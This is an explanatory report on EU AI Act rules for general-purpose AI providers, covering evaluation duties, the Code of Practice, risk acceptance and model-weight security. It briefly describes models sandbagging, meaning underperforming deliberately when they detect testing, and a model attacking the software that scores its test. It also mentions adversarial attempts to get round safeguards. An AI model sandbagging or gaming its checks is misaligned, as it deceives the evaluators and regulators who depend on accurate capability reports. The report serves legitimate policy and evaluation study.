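# Research and safety commitments required of general-purpose AI providers under EU rules

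## The AI Act's aims and its rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models inside many of those products and binds the companies that develop such models and offer them on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes in detail how a company can meet its Chapter V duties.

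Discussion of these rules often confuses three activities that the law treats differently. The first is a company's research on its own model, such as testing whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The Act requires such research for the most advanced models. The second is access for outsiders, such as university groups or specialist testing firms, to examine the model. Chapter V gives researchers no right to this access, although companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise some. The third is general safety research on problems that reach beyond one model's compliance, such as how to detect deception in any language model. Neither the Act nor the Code sets an amount or share of money, staff time or computing power that a company must devote to it.

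In practice the activities overlap. A team that tests its own model for dangerous biological knowledge may invent a better test, and other companies benefit if the team publishes it. But the legal duty concerns the company's own model, so a company can meet it by applying the best existing methods to that model, without adding anything to the field.

### The aims in Article 1

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the opening articles of the Act as they have stood since July 2026. Under Article 1(1), the Act aims to improve the working of the EU's internal market and to encourage people and businesses to adopt "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. It seeks strong protection for people's health and safety and for the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It also aims to support innovation.

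The single market comes first among the Act's aims partly because the EU adopted the Act chiefly under Article 114 of its founding treaty, which lets it align national laws for the sake of that market. The European Commission connects the aims in its FAQ on the Act. It says that AI can endanger safety and rights, that the resulting legal uncertainty and lack of trust may slow uptake, and that separate national responses could split the market. Protecting safety and rights is therefore both an aim in itself and a condition for selling the technology. Progress in the science of AI safety is not one of the stated aims. It could serve several of them, but that gives it a weaker basis in the Act than being an aim itself.

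### Which models and which companies

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into many other products. The definition includes, as a typical case, models trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision, where a model learns by predicting parts of its own training material. Unlike a system, a model lacks the further components, such as a user interface, that would make it usable on its own. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications).

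Article 3(3) defines a provider as the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A developer based outside the EU, for example in California or China, is also a provider if it offers a model in the EU. Before offering the model there, it must appoint a representative established in the EU, subject to an exception for some open-source models.

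Within this group, the Act has a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

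*Art. 51 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of Chapter V, includes the matching recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles). Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control over a model, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. Systemic risk in the Act is therefore broader than catastrophic risk as AI safety researchers usually understand it.

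This kind of capability test is hard to apply in advance, so Article 51 adds a threshold based on training computation. If training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The count includes pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. According to recital 112, providers can know this before training ends because they plan large training runs and reserve the hardware beforehand.

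A provider can challenge the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept them. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. In doing so, it considers criteria such as the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider that disagrees may ask for reassessment after six months.

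The definition and the 10^25 threshold can come to cover different models. A model that is among the "most advanced" today may be well behind the frontier in two years, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The Commission has the power to do so and lists the threshold as under review. Critics have called for a change since before the rules applied.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

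Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with an exception for open-source releases. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office on request (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
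| Information for companies that build the model into their own products (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the content used for training (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation that reflects the state of the art, including adversarial testing (Art. 55(1)(a)) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level (Art. 55(1)(b)) | No | No | Yes |
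| Tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents (Art. 55(1)(c)) | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55(1)(d)) | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exception, a provider must license the model so that anyone can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the parameters (including the weights, the numbers that training produces), the architecture and information on use. According to recital 103, a provider that charges for the model, or earns money from it through paid technical support, should not benefit from the exception. Providers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because open weights reveal little about the training data. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. According to recital 112, compliance measures may be harder to carry out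 once such a model has been released openly.

Article 53 requires the provider of an ordinary model to document how it tested the model and what it found. Only Article 55(1)(a) expressly requires evaluation, and it is the main legal basis for compulsory safety research under the Act.

The evaluation that Article 55 requires is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so it has to address the risks of the provider's own model. It includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards. It must also reflect the state of the art, so a provider cannot keep using a set of tests from 2025 if researchers have since shown that models can recognise and evade them. Providers must therefore follow the research and employ people able to apply it, but Article 55 does not require them to produce or fund research beyond what their own models need.

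Article 55 gives little detail on evaluations and does not mention external testers. Recital 114 refers to adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code provides the detail, including which evaluations to run and when to bring in independent testers.

### The legal status of the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only models with systemic risk.

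Providers do not have to sign the code of practice. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a company may also sign only part of it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The duties apply to providers whether or not they sign.

What a signature is worth in law is a common source of error. The entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is typical in telling readers that EU regulators "will assume" that a company following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements. That would be a presumption of conformity, a device from EU product law. Where it applies, the authorities must treat a product as compliant unless they can show that it is not. Articles 53(4) and 55(2), whose wording is nearly identical, attach this presumption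 to something else. They offer a provider three routes:

- It may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance", until a harmonised standard is available.
- It may comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. This route carries the presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question.
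- It may show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses.

The Code's list of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The legislature confirmed this reading in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the digital omnibus. Recital 41 describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

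The same law removed a power that had made the matter less clear. The old Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding executive measure, and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (the body of member-state representatives), and publishes the result. It had already done this for the present Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* dates the favourable opinion to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

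The amendment removed the procedure for approving codes, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code. Recital 41 resolves this by allowing reliance on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with authorised representatives, but the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. According to the Commission's guidelines for providers, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, the Commission "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" when companies adhere to an adequate code, and these companies also benefit from "increased trust". The Commission can revise this enforcement policy, and even under it the AI Office can conclude that a signatory followed the Code but breached Article 55. Any fine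 depends on the Act.

A measure in the Code therefore carries less weight than an article of the Act, but more than a corporate pledge. A signatory that departs from the measure can no longer rely on it to show compliance and must find another way to do so. A company that never signed may ignore the measure if it can satisfy the Commission by other means that it evaluates its models and controls their risks.

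### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines began. The AI Office planned to spend the year in between helping providers comply, particularly signatories of the Code, according to the Commission announcement carried by EUbusiness. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

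The digital omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a large part of the Act but did not change the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, the article on fines for their providers, or the 2025, 2026 and 2027 dates above. The postponed rules are those for high-risk AI systems, for which the standards and national authorities were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment or law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

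Besides the change to Article 56(6), a few other amendments affect general-purpose AI providers. The AI Office is now also the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from another company in the same group. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the Office to adequate resources for enforcement, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations.

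The change closest to research is a new Article 4a. Research into bias often needs data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a(2) allows providers of AI models to process it, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The paragraph explicitly makes this work voluntary.

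### Provisions on research funding

Recital 142 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 142* page, encourages member states to promote research and development by "allocating sufficient resources, including public and Union funding". It is sometimes cited in arguments that the Act expects companies to invest in research, but it does not extend this encouragement to providers. The research it describes is on AI that improves accessibility for people with disabilities, reduces social and economic inequality or helps to meet environmental targets, not on making AI itself safe. Recitals also help to interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot create duties on their own.

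Recital 144, a neighbouring passage reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, has the same addressee and says that EU funding programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe should, as appropriate, contribute to the Act's objectives. The largest sum the Commission mentions in its answers on funding is nearly €700 million for the GenAI4EU initiative, to develop and deploy generative AI in strategic sectors. The AI Office also uses public money to buy some safety work directly. A recent call for tenders for technical assistance included a lot dedicated to evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

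The Code addresses the subject more directly. In the recitals to its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, signatories recognise that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merit significant investment of time and resources" and that the chapter should encourage providers "to advance the state of the art in AI safety and security". Neither statement gives a figure, a deadline or a way to check whether a company has done enough, and the second only describes encouragement.

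Commitment 8 is the operative commitment closest to a research requirement. Under it, signatories allocate "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. A regulator could use it against a company whose risk team was too small for the models it was releasing, but it would be of little use against one that had a well-staffed risk team and no research programme beyond its own products.

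## The research providers must do on their own models

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The article does not contain the word "research", but "possible" and "sources" make this a duty to investigate. A provider must find out what its own model could do and why, and whether the safeguards hold when people attack them, without waiting for someone else to demonstrate a danger.

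The Code's Safety and Security chapter divides this investigation into steps. Suppose a signatory is training a flagship model that can write and run software, use a web browser and work unattended for days. The training run will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, so the company has notified the Commission. One concern is that criminals could use the model to break into computer networks.

### Framework, risks and scenarios

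The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1), which sets out how it assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of approving it.

In its Framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It must do this for each risk that it divides into tiers, and explain its assumptions. It may base the estimate on surveys or on joint work with other providers.

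During training, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points set in advance, such as each doubling of training compute. These tests need not meet the scientific standards in Appendix 3. If they show hacking skill rising faster than expected, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

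The full assessment starts with a list of risks. For every model, the list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which qualify as systemic. It considers the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances (what the conditions of use make possible, such as access to tools).

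For each risk, the company writes scenarios (Measure 2.2). One for cyber offence might involve a small criminal group that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and then attacks hospitals that run the software. The scenario affects later testing, because the company's testers must be at least as skilled as these attackers at getting the most out of the model.

The company then gathers "model-independent information" (Measure 3.1), which it could use to assess several models. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews and consultations with people the model may affect. This is the closest the Code's compulsory work comes to general safety research. But Measure 3.1 does not require the company to publish what it learns, and a company could meet much of the requirement by reading other people's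 work.

### Evaluating the model

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The methods it lists include question-and-answer sets and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It also lists model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it.

The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's capabilities, which a fixed set of tests cannot provide. In the hacking example, testers might give the model a simulated company network, let it work freely and read the record of its actions. They could discover that it attacks the software that scores the test, which nobody had planned to measure.

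Appendix 3.1 adds three standards commonly used in published science. Internal validity means that results must be as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A set of hacking puzzles would fail this standard if the solutions were in the model's training data, or if the company ran each puzzle once and ignored chance variation. External validity means that results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Results from a simulated network without defenders may be a poor guide to what a model could do on a bank's network, so the company should document such differences. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show reproducibility through peer review or by securely giving the AI Office its evaluation code.

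A model can also look weaker in tests than it is. It may refuse the task, run out of computing time or lack a tool that an attacker would give it. It may also deliberately underperform because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires model elicitation, which is technical work to bring out the model's full capabilities. If the criminals in the scenario could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the company must do the same. The company must also reproduce the conditions in which it expects customers to use the model.

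Companies' public reports give some idea of how they do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It records that Anthropic varied the computation available to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, during tests. Anthropic used flexible limits on output length in cyber evaluations. In some weapons evaluations it reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is more realistic than a single attempt because an attacker can also try five times, but it is little help against sandbagging, since a model can hide an ability on all five attempts.

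The company must also test its safeguards (Appendix 3.3). The more its case for release depends on a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests, the more thoroughly it must try to defeat that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective, for example if users share ways around it.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. A PhD, the design of a published evaluation method or three years' relevant experience can each indicate that a person qualifies. Teams need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activations. They also need enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot a software bug or a refusal that has artificially lowered a score. The appendix gives 20 business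 days as an example of an evaluation period that suits most risks and methods. This is not a minimum, but a company that allowed only one week would have to explain why. Independent external evaluators must normally take part, with adequate access and resources of their own.

None of this settles how much testing is enough. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU principle of proportionality to this question in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. The principle requires that an evaluation demanded by the regulator be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. They suggest judging suitability by whether a test is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal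 capacity.

They apply the principle to almost the same scenario, an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source code, and compare three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval points the model to code segments with artificially planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench comes closer to the working conditions of security professionals and covers more stages of an attack. It takes considerably more effort to set up.
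- CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities, which makes the results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A company can start with the cheapest test and move up when the result is inconclusive or suggests higher risk. A new flagship model would probably score highly on the cheap test, so its provider would soon need the expensive ones. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size, but also consider how far the provider created its own constraints. A rushed launch date that a company set itself, for example, should count against it. They acknowledge that no scientifically grounded method yet exists for deciding when a regulator may proportionately require a given evaluation. The AI Office therefore has to enforce the duty to evaluate without one.

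### Deciding whether to release it

After testing, the company models how its AI could lead to the harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). Even after weeks of careful measurement, the estimate may be a label such as "moderate" rather than a probability distribution, and two companies may mean different things by the same label.

The company then compares the estimate with the acceptance criteria in its Framework (Measure 4.1). For the four compulsory risks, it must write and justify its own measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In this example, a tier 2 model might be able to exploit known flaws in small networks, and a tier 3 model might be able to break into a well-defended network unaided.

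The provider must also apply a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that missed something, and safeguards that attackers may defeat. If the model completed several but not all of the tier 3 tasks, a provider with a sensible margin would treat it as a tier 3 model.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may release the model, or continue to develop and use it, only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

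Measure 5.1 lists possible safeguards, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages. The company's safeguards must be robust enough under attack and suit the way it distributes the model. For instance, monitoring on its own servers doesn't cover copies that people have downloaded. In the example, the company might reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted security firms and block them for everyone else. It would then have to test whether ordinary users can get around the block.

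### The Model Report

The company must send the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment 7) by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version. It may withhold passages only where national security law requires it.

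The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It gives all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explains how the company ran and scored the tests. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see the behaviour behind a score, and the Office can ask for more. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities, which shows how much safety depends on the safeguards.

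The public sees less of this information than the AI Office does. A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Many companies also publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, but it doesn't have to include everything the AI Office receives.

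G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42 promises detailed reports on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months. The Code sets the same interval for signatories to update the reports on their most capable models, with some exceptions. But G42's reports go to its own governance board and executive committee, whereas signatories must send theirs to a regulator that can now impose fines.

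Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that shortly before those powers began, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with it. Such an account shows how a company understands its commitments, but the AI Office judges whether the company's evaluations are good enough, using the unredacted Model Reports.

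### A standard that rises with the science

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" recurs throughout these measures. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available. So a company cannot defend an outdated test by showing that all its competitors use it.

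The standard also rises without any amendment to the Code. Suppose that, three months after the release, a university group publishes a much better way to detect sandbagging. Material improvements in evaluation methods are among the grounds that can require a company to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6, if they give the company reason to believe that its case for release no longer holds. The company must also review its Framework at least every 12 months after release and keep it at the state of the art.

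Under recital (a), a provider may instead use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model cannot complete even simple hacking tasks with every reasonable aid, the provider does not need the most elaborate test to show that the model poses no hacking risk.

It is often unclear which methods are state of the art. The Act does not describe them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail and to change with the science. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that Article 55 made evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, leaving providers to do so while the methods were still in dispute. The Code narrows the problem somewhat by requiring signatories to be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office, which can then compare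 different companies' explanations.

The standard depends on what people publish, since a company can hardly be in breach for failing to use a method that a competitor has kept secret. This gives companies a small reason not to publish better tests, because publishing one raises the standard for themselves as well as for their competitors.

### Whether a provider must invent missing methods

If the company finds no reliable way to tell whether its model is hiding hacking ability during tests, the wording of Article 55(1)(a) suggests that it need not invent one. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is possible only if such protocols already exist. The Code's definition also refers to existing research. The words "at least" allow a company to do more but do not require it to.

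Other provisions are more demanding. The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate possible risks has no exception for risks that are hard to measure. The Code often requires "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether they are best practice, state of the art or something more innovative. A safeguard that does not work is therefore not appropriate, even if it is the best one available. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators time to "design and/or adapt" their tests, and how much time depends on how novel the method is. Building a new test for a new capability is therefore an ordinary part of the work, although solving sandbagging in general would go well beyond that.

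Measure 4.2 puts the strongest pressure on companies to do research. If no existing method can support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, the company may not proceed. It can either develop a better method or change the model or its release until existing methods are enough, for example by removing the hacking tools, limiting access or waiting. The Code does not oblige it to choose research, so in effect a company must invent a method only if it insists on a release that it cannot otherwise justify.

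How much pressure this creates depends on the acceptance criteria, which the company writes. It could treat the missing evidence as one more uncertainty, widen the safety margin and release the model. The Code allows something similar when a company has searched properly for a qualified external evaluator and found none: the company may continue, but must take the added uncertainty into account. However, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science does not allow a complete assessment, so they should not treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

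The AI Office would have its strongest case against a company whose model had clearly dangerous abilities and safeguards that nobody could test properly. It would struggle against a company that argued plausibly that its model's abilities were modest.

### Encouragement and resources for research

Recital (f), headed "Principle of Innovation in AI Safety and Security", encourages providers to advance the state of the art and gives examples of such progress. One is a safeguard that reduces the risk of biological weapons without unduly weakening the model's usefulness in medicine, which takes more technical effort than blocking the whole subject. Another is an alternative method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, which the recital says merits consideration for wider adoption.

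A company that has found a better method can cite recital (f) to defend departing from the usual one. The AI Office could cite it to support a demanding reading of "appropriate". But the recital only encourages progress, so a company that made none in a given year would not breach it.

Commitment 8 concerns the company's organisation. Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each. A board committee oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research or product manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not run research or products that may create the risks. Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate, checks whether risk management is adequate. A company that follows this suggested structure, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled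 the measure. Measure 8.3 adds a "healthy risk culture", with indicators such as staff who feel able to raise concerns and a rule against retaliation.

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and compute to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the risks of the company's models, regardless of its revenue or total research budget. A start-up with a very capable model may therefore need a large team relative to its size.

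The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets all three measures, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. It provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and covers Measure 8.2 in less depth.

Appendix 3.4 will be easier for a regulator to apply than recital (f) or Measure 8.2, neither of which specifies an amount. The AI Office can ask how many days the evaluators had, whether they could repeat failed runs and whether anyone checked the results for bugs. It could judge from the answers whether the company had put enough resources into evaluating a particular model, but it would learn nothing about the company's wider research.

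### Lighter duties for some models and companies

A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model a few months later may face fewer requirements for it. Under Appendix 2, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there is no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The company must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report, but it does not need external evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary of the report.

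The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 also qualifies if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. Some models are therefore exempt based on comparison with older ones that were never fully assessed. The effect on flagship models is small, because a new flagship would score well above a model from early 2025. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

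Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may shorten their Model Reports to reflect their size and capacity. They may also make one board member mainly responsible for risk oversight and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They must still evaluate their models, and Measure 4.2 applies to them in full.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under these duties. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, cites estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, these lighter duties will cover many more models.

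### Problems in practice

The most common criticism is that providers have too much discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies can both meet the standard of rigour and still produce results that the AI Office cannot compare. GovAI also observes that companies have mostly evaluated the ordinary public version of a model, and have been less consistent in evaluating others, such as those in trusted access programmes. In the hacking example, the vetted security firms would have such a version, and it would be more dangerous than the public one. The Code covers it in principle, since its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

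Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the related complaint that providers do not have to disclose, as decisions, the judgements that precede their results, such as what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these judgements visible. Her complaint somewhat overstates the gap in the Code, since signatories must justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But no measure expressly requires a company to report when it stopped testing and why, and the public would rarely find out.

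In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) show how much such choices can matter. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four compulsory risks and ran them on 18 models. They tested each item in its original form, in four variations meant to preserve the harm, and in a simulated work setting with documents and pressure to complete a task. They left the original form out of the final score because models may have memorised it.

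When the researchers counted each item's worst result instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores cannot exceed their average. Human reviewers also found that only 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the same harm, so part of the variation may come from changed questions. The size of the fall still matters for misuse, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. A company that reported only averages could give a misleading picture of its safeguards.

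The dashboard also lets users choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. The result depends only on the model's behaviour at *w* = 0 and only on its capability at *w* = 1, where a more capable model looks riskier however well it behaves. Changing *w* can reorder the models considerably without any new evidence. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance.

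Public benchmarks also leave some of the Code's risks uncovered. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped existing benchmark questions to those risks and, according to Emmerson and colleagues, found substantial gaps. A company that relied on public benchmarks would learn little about the risks in these gaps, so the Code's requirements for open-ended testing and appropriate methods matter most there.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, strain the measures further. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once they are in use. They recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave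 away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the case illustrates the problem of external validity, because good results in one office did not carry over to another.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose judging agents by the whole sequence of their actions, including how they use tools and recover from errors. Under their scheme, an agent that acts unsafely in at least 20% of cases gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does otherwise. They have not yet validated the scheme in real deployments.

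The Code already contains parts of this approach. A provider must give the AI Office records of action sequences that materially inform its understanding of a risk, test the model with the tools it expects customers to use, and reassess it when material changes in tools or uses undermine the case for release. But the duty to match expected uses covers only integrations that the provider itself plans or considers, and those it knows of for similar models. If a customer gives the hypothetical model control of a company's servers in a way its provider doesn't know about, that combination may go into use untested.

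## Security against theft and tampering

The safeguards in the previous section work only while the company controls its model. Someone who stole the parameters of the model in the hacking example could run a copy on their own computers, and the company could not monitor its use, block its strongest hacking abilities, or recall it. They could also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests.

Article 55(1)(d), in the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and attempts to get around safety measures. They can protect the model by securing its weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with both digital and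 physical access controls.

The weights matter most because they contain the result of all the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would therefore avoid almost all of the expense. They would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

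Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise. They fill terabytes of storage, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice, and few employees need to read them in full.

### The Security Goal

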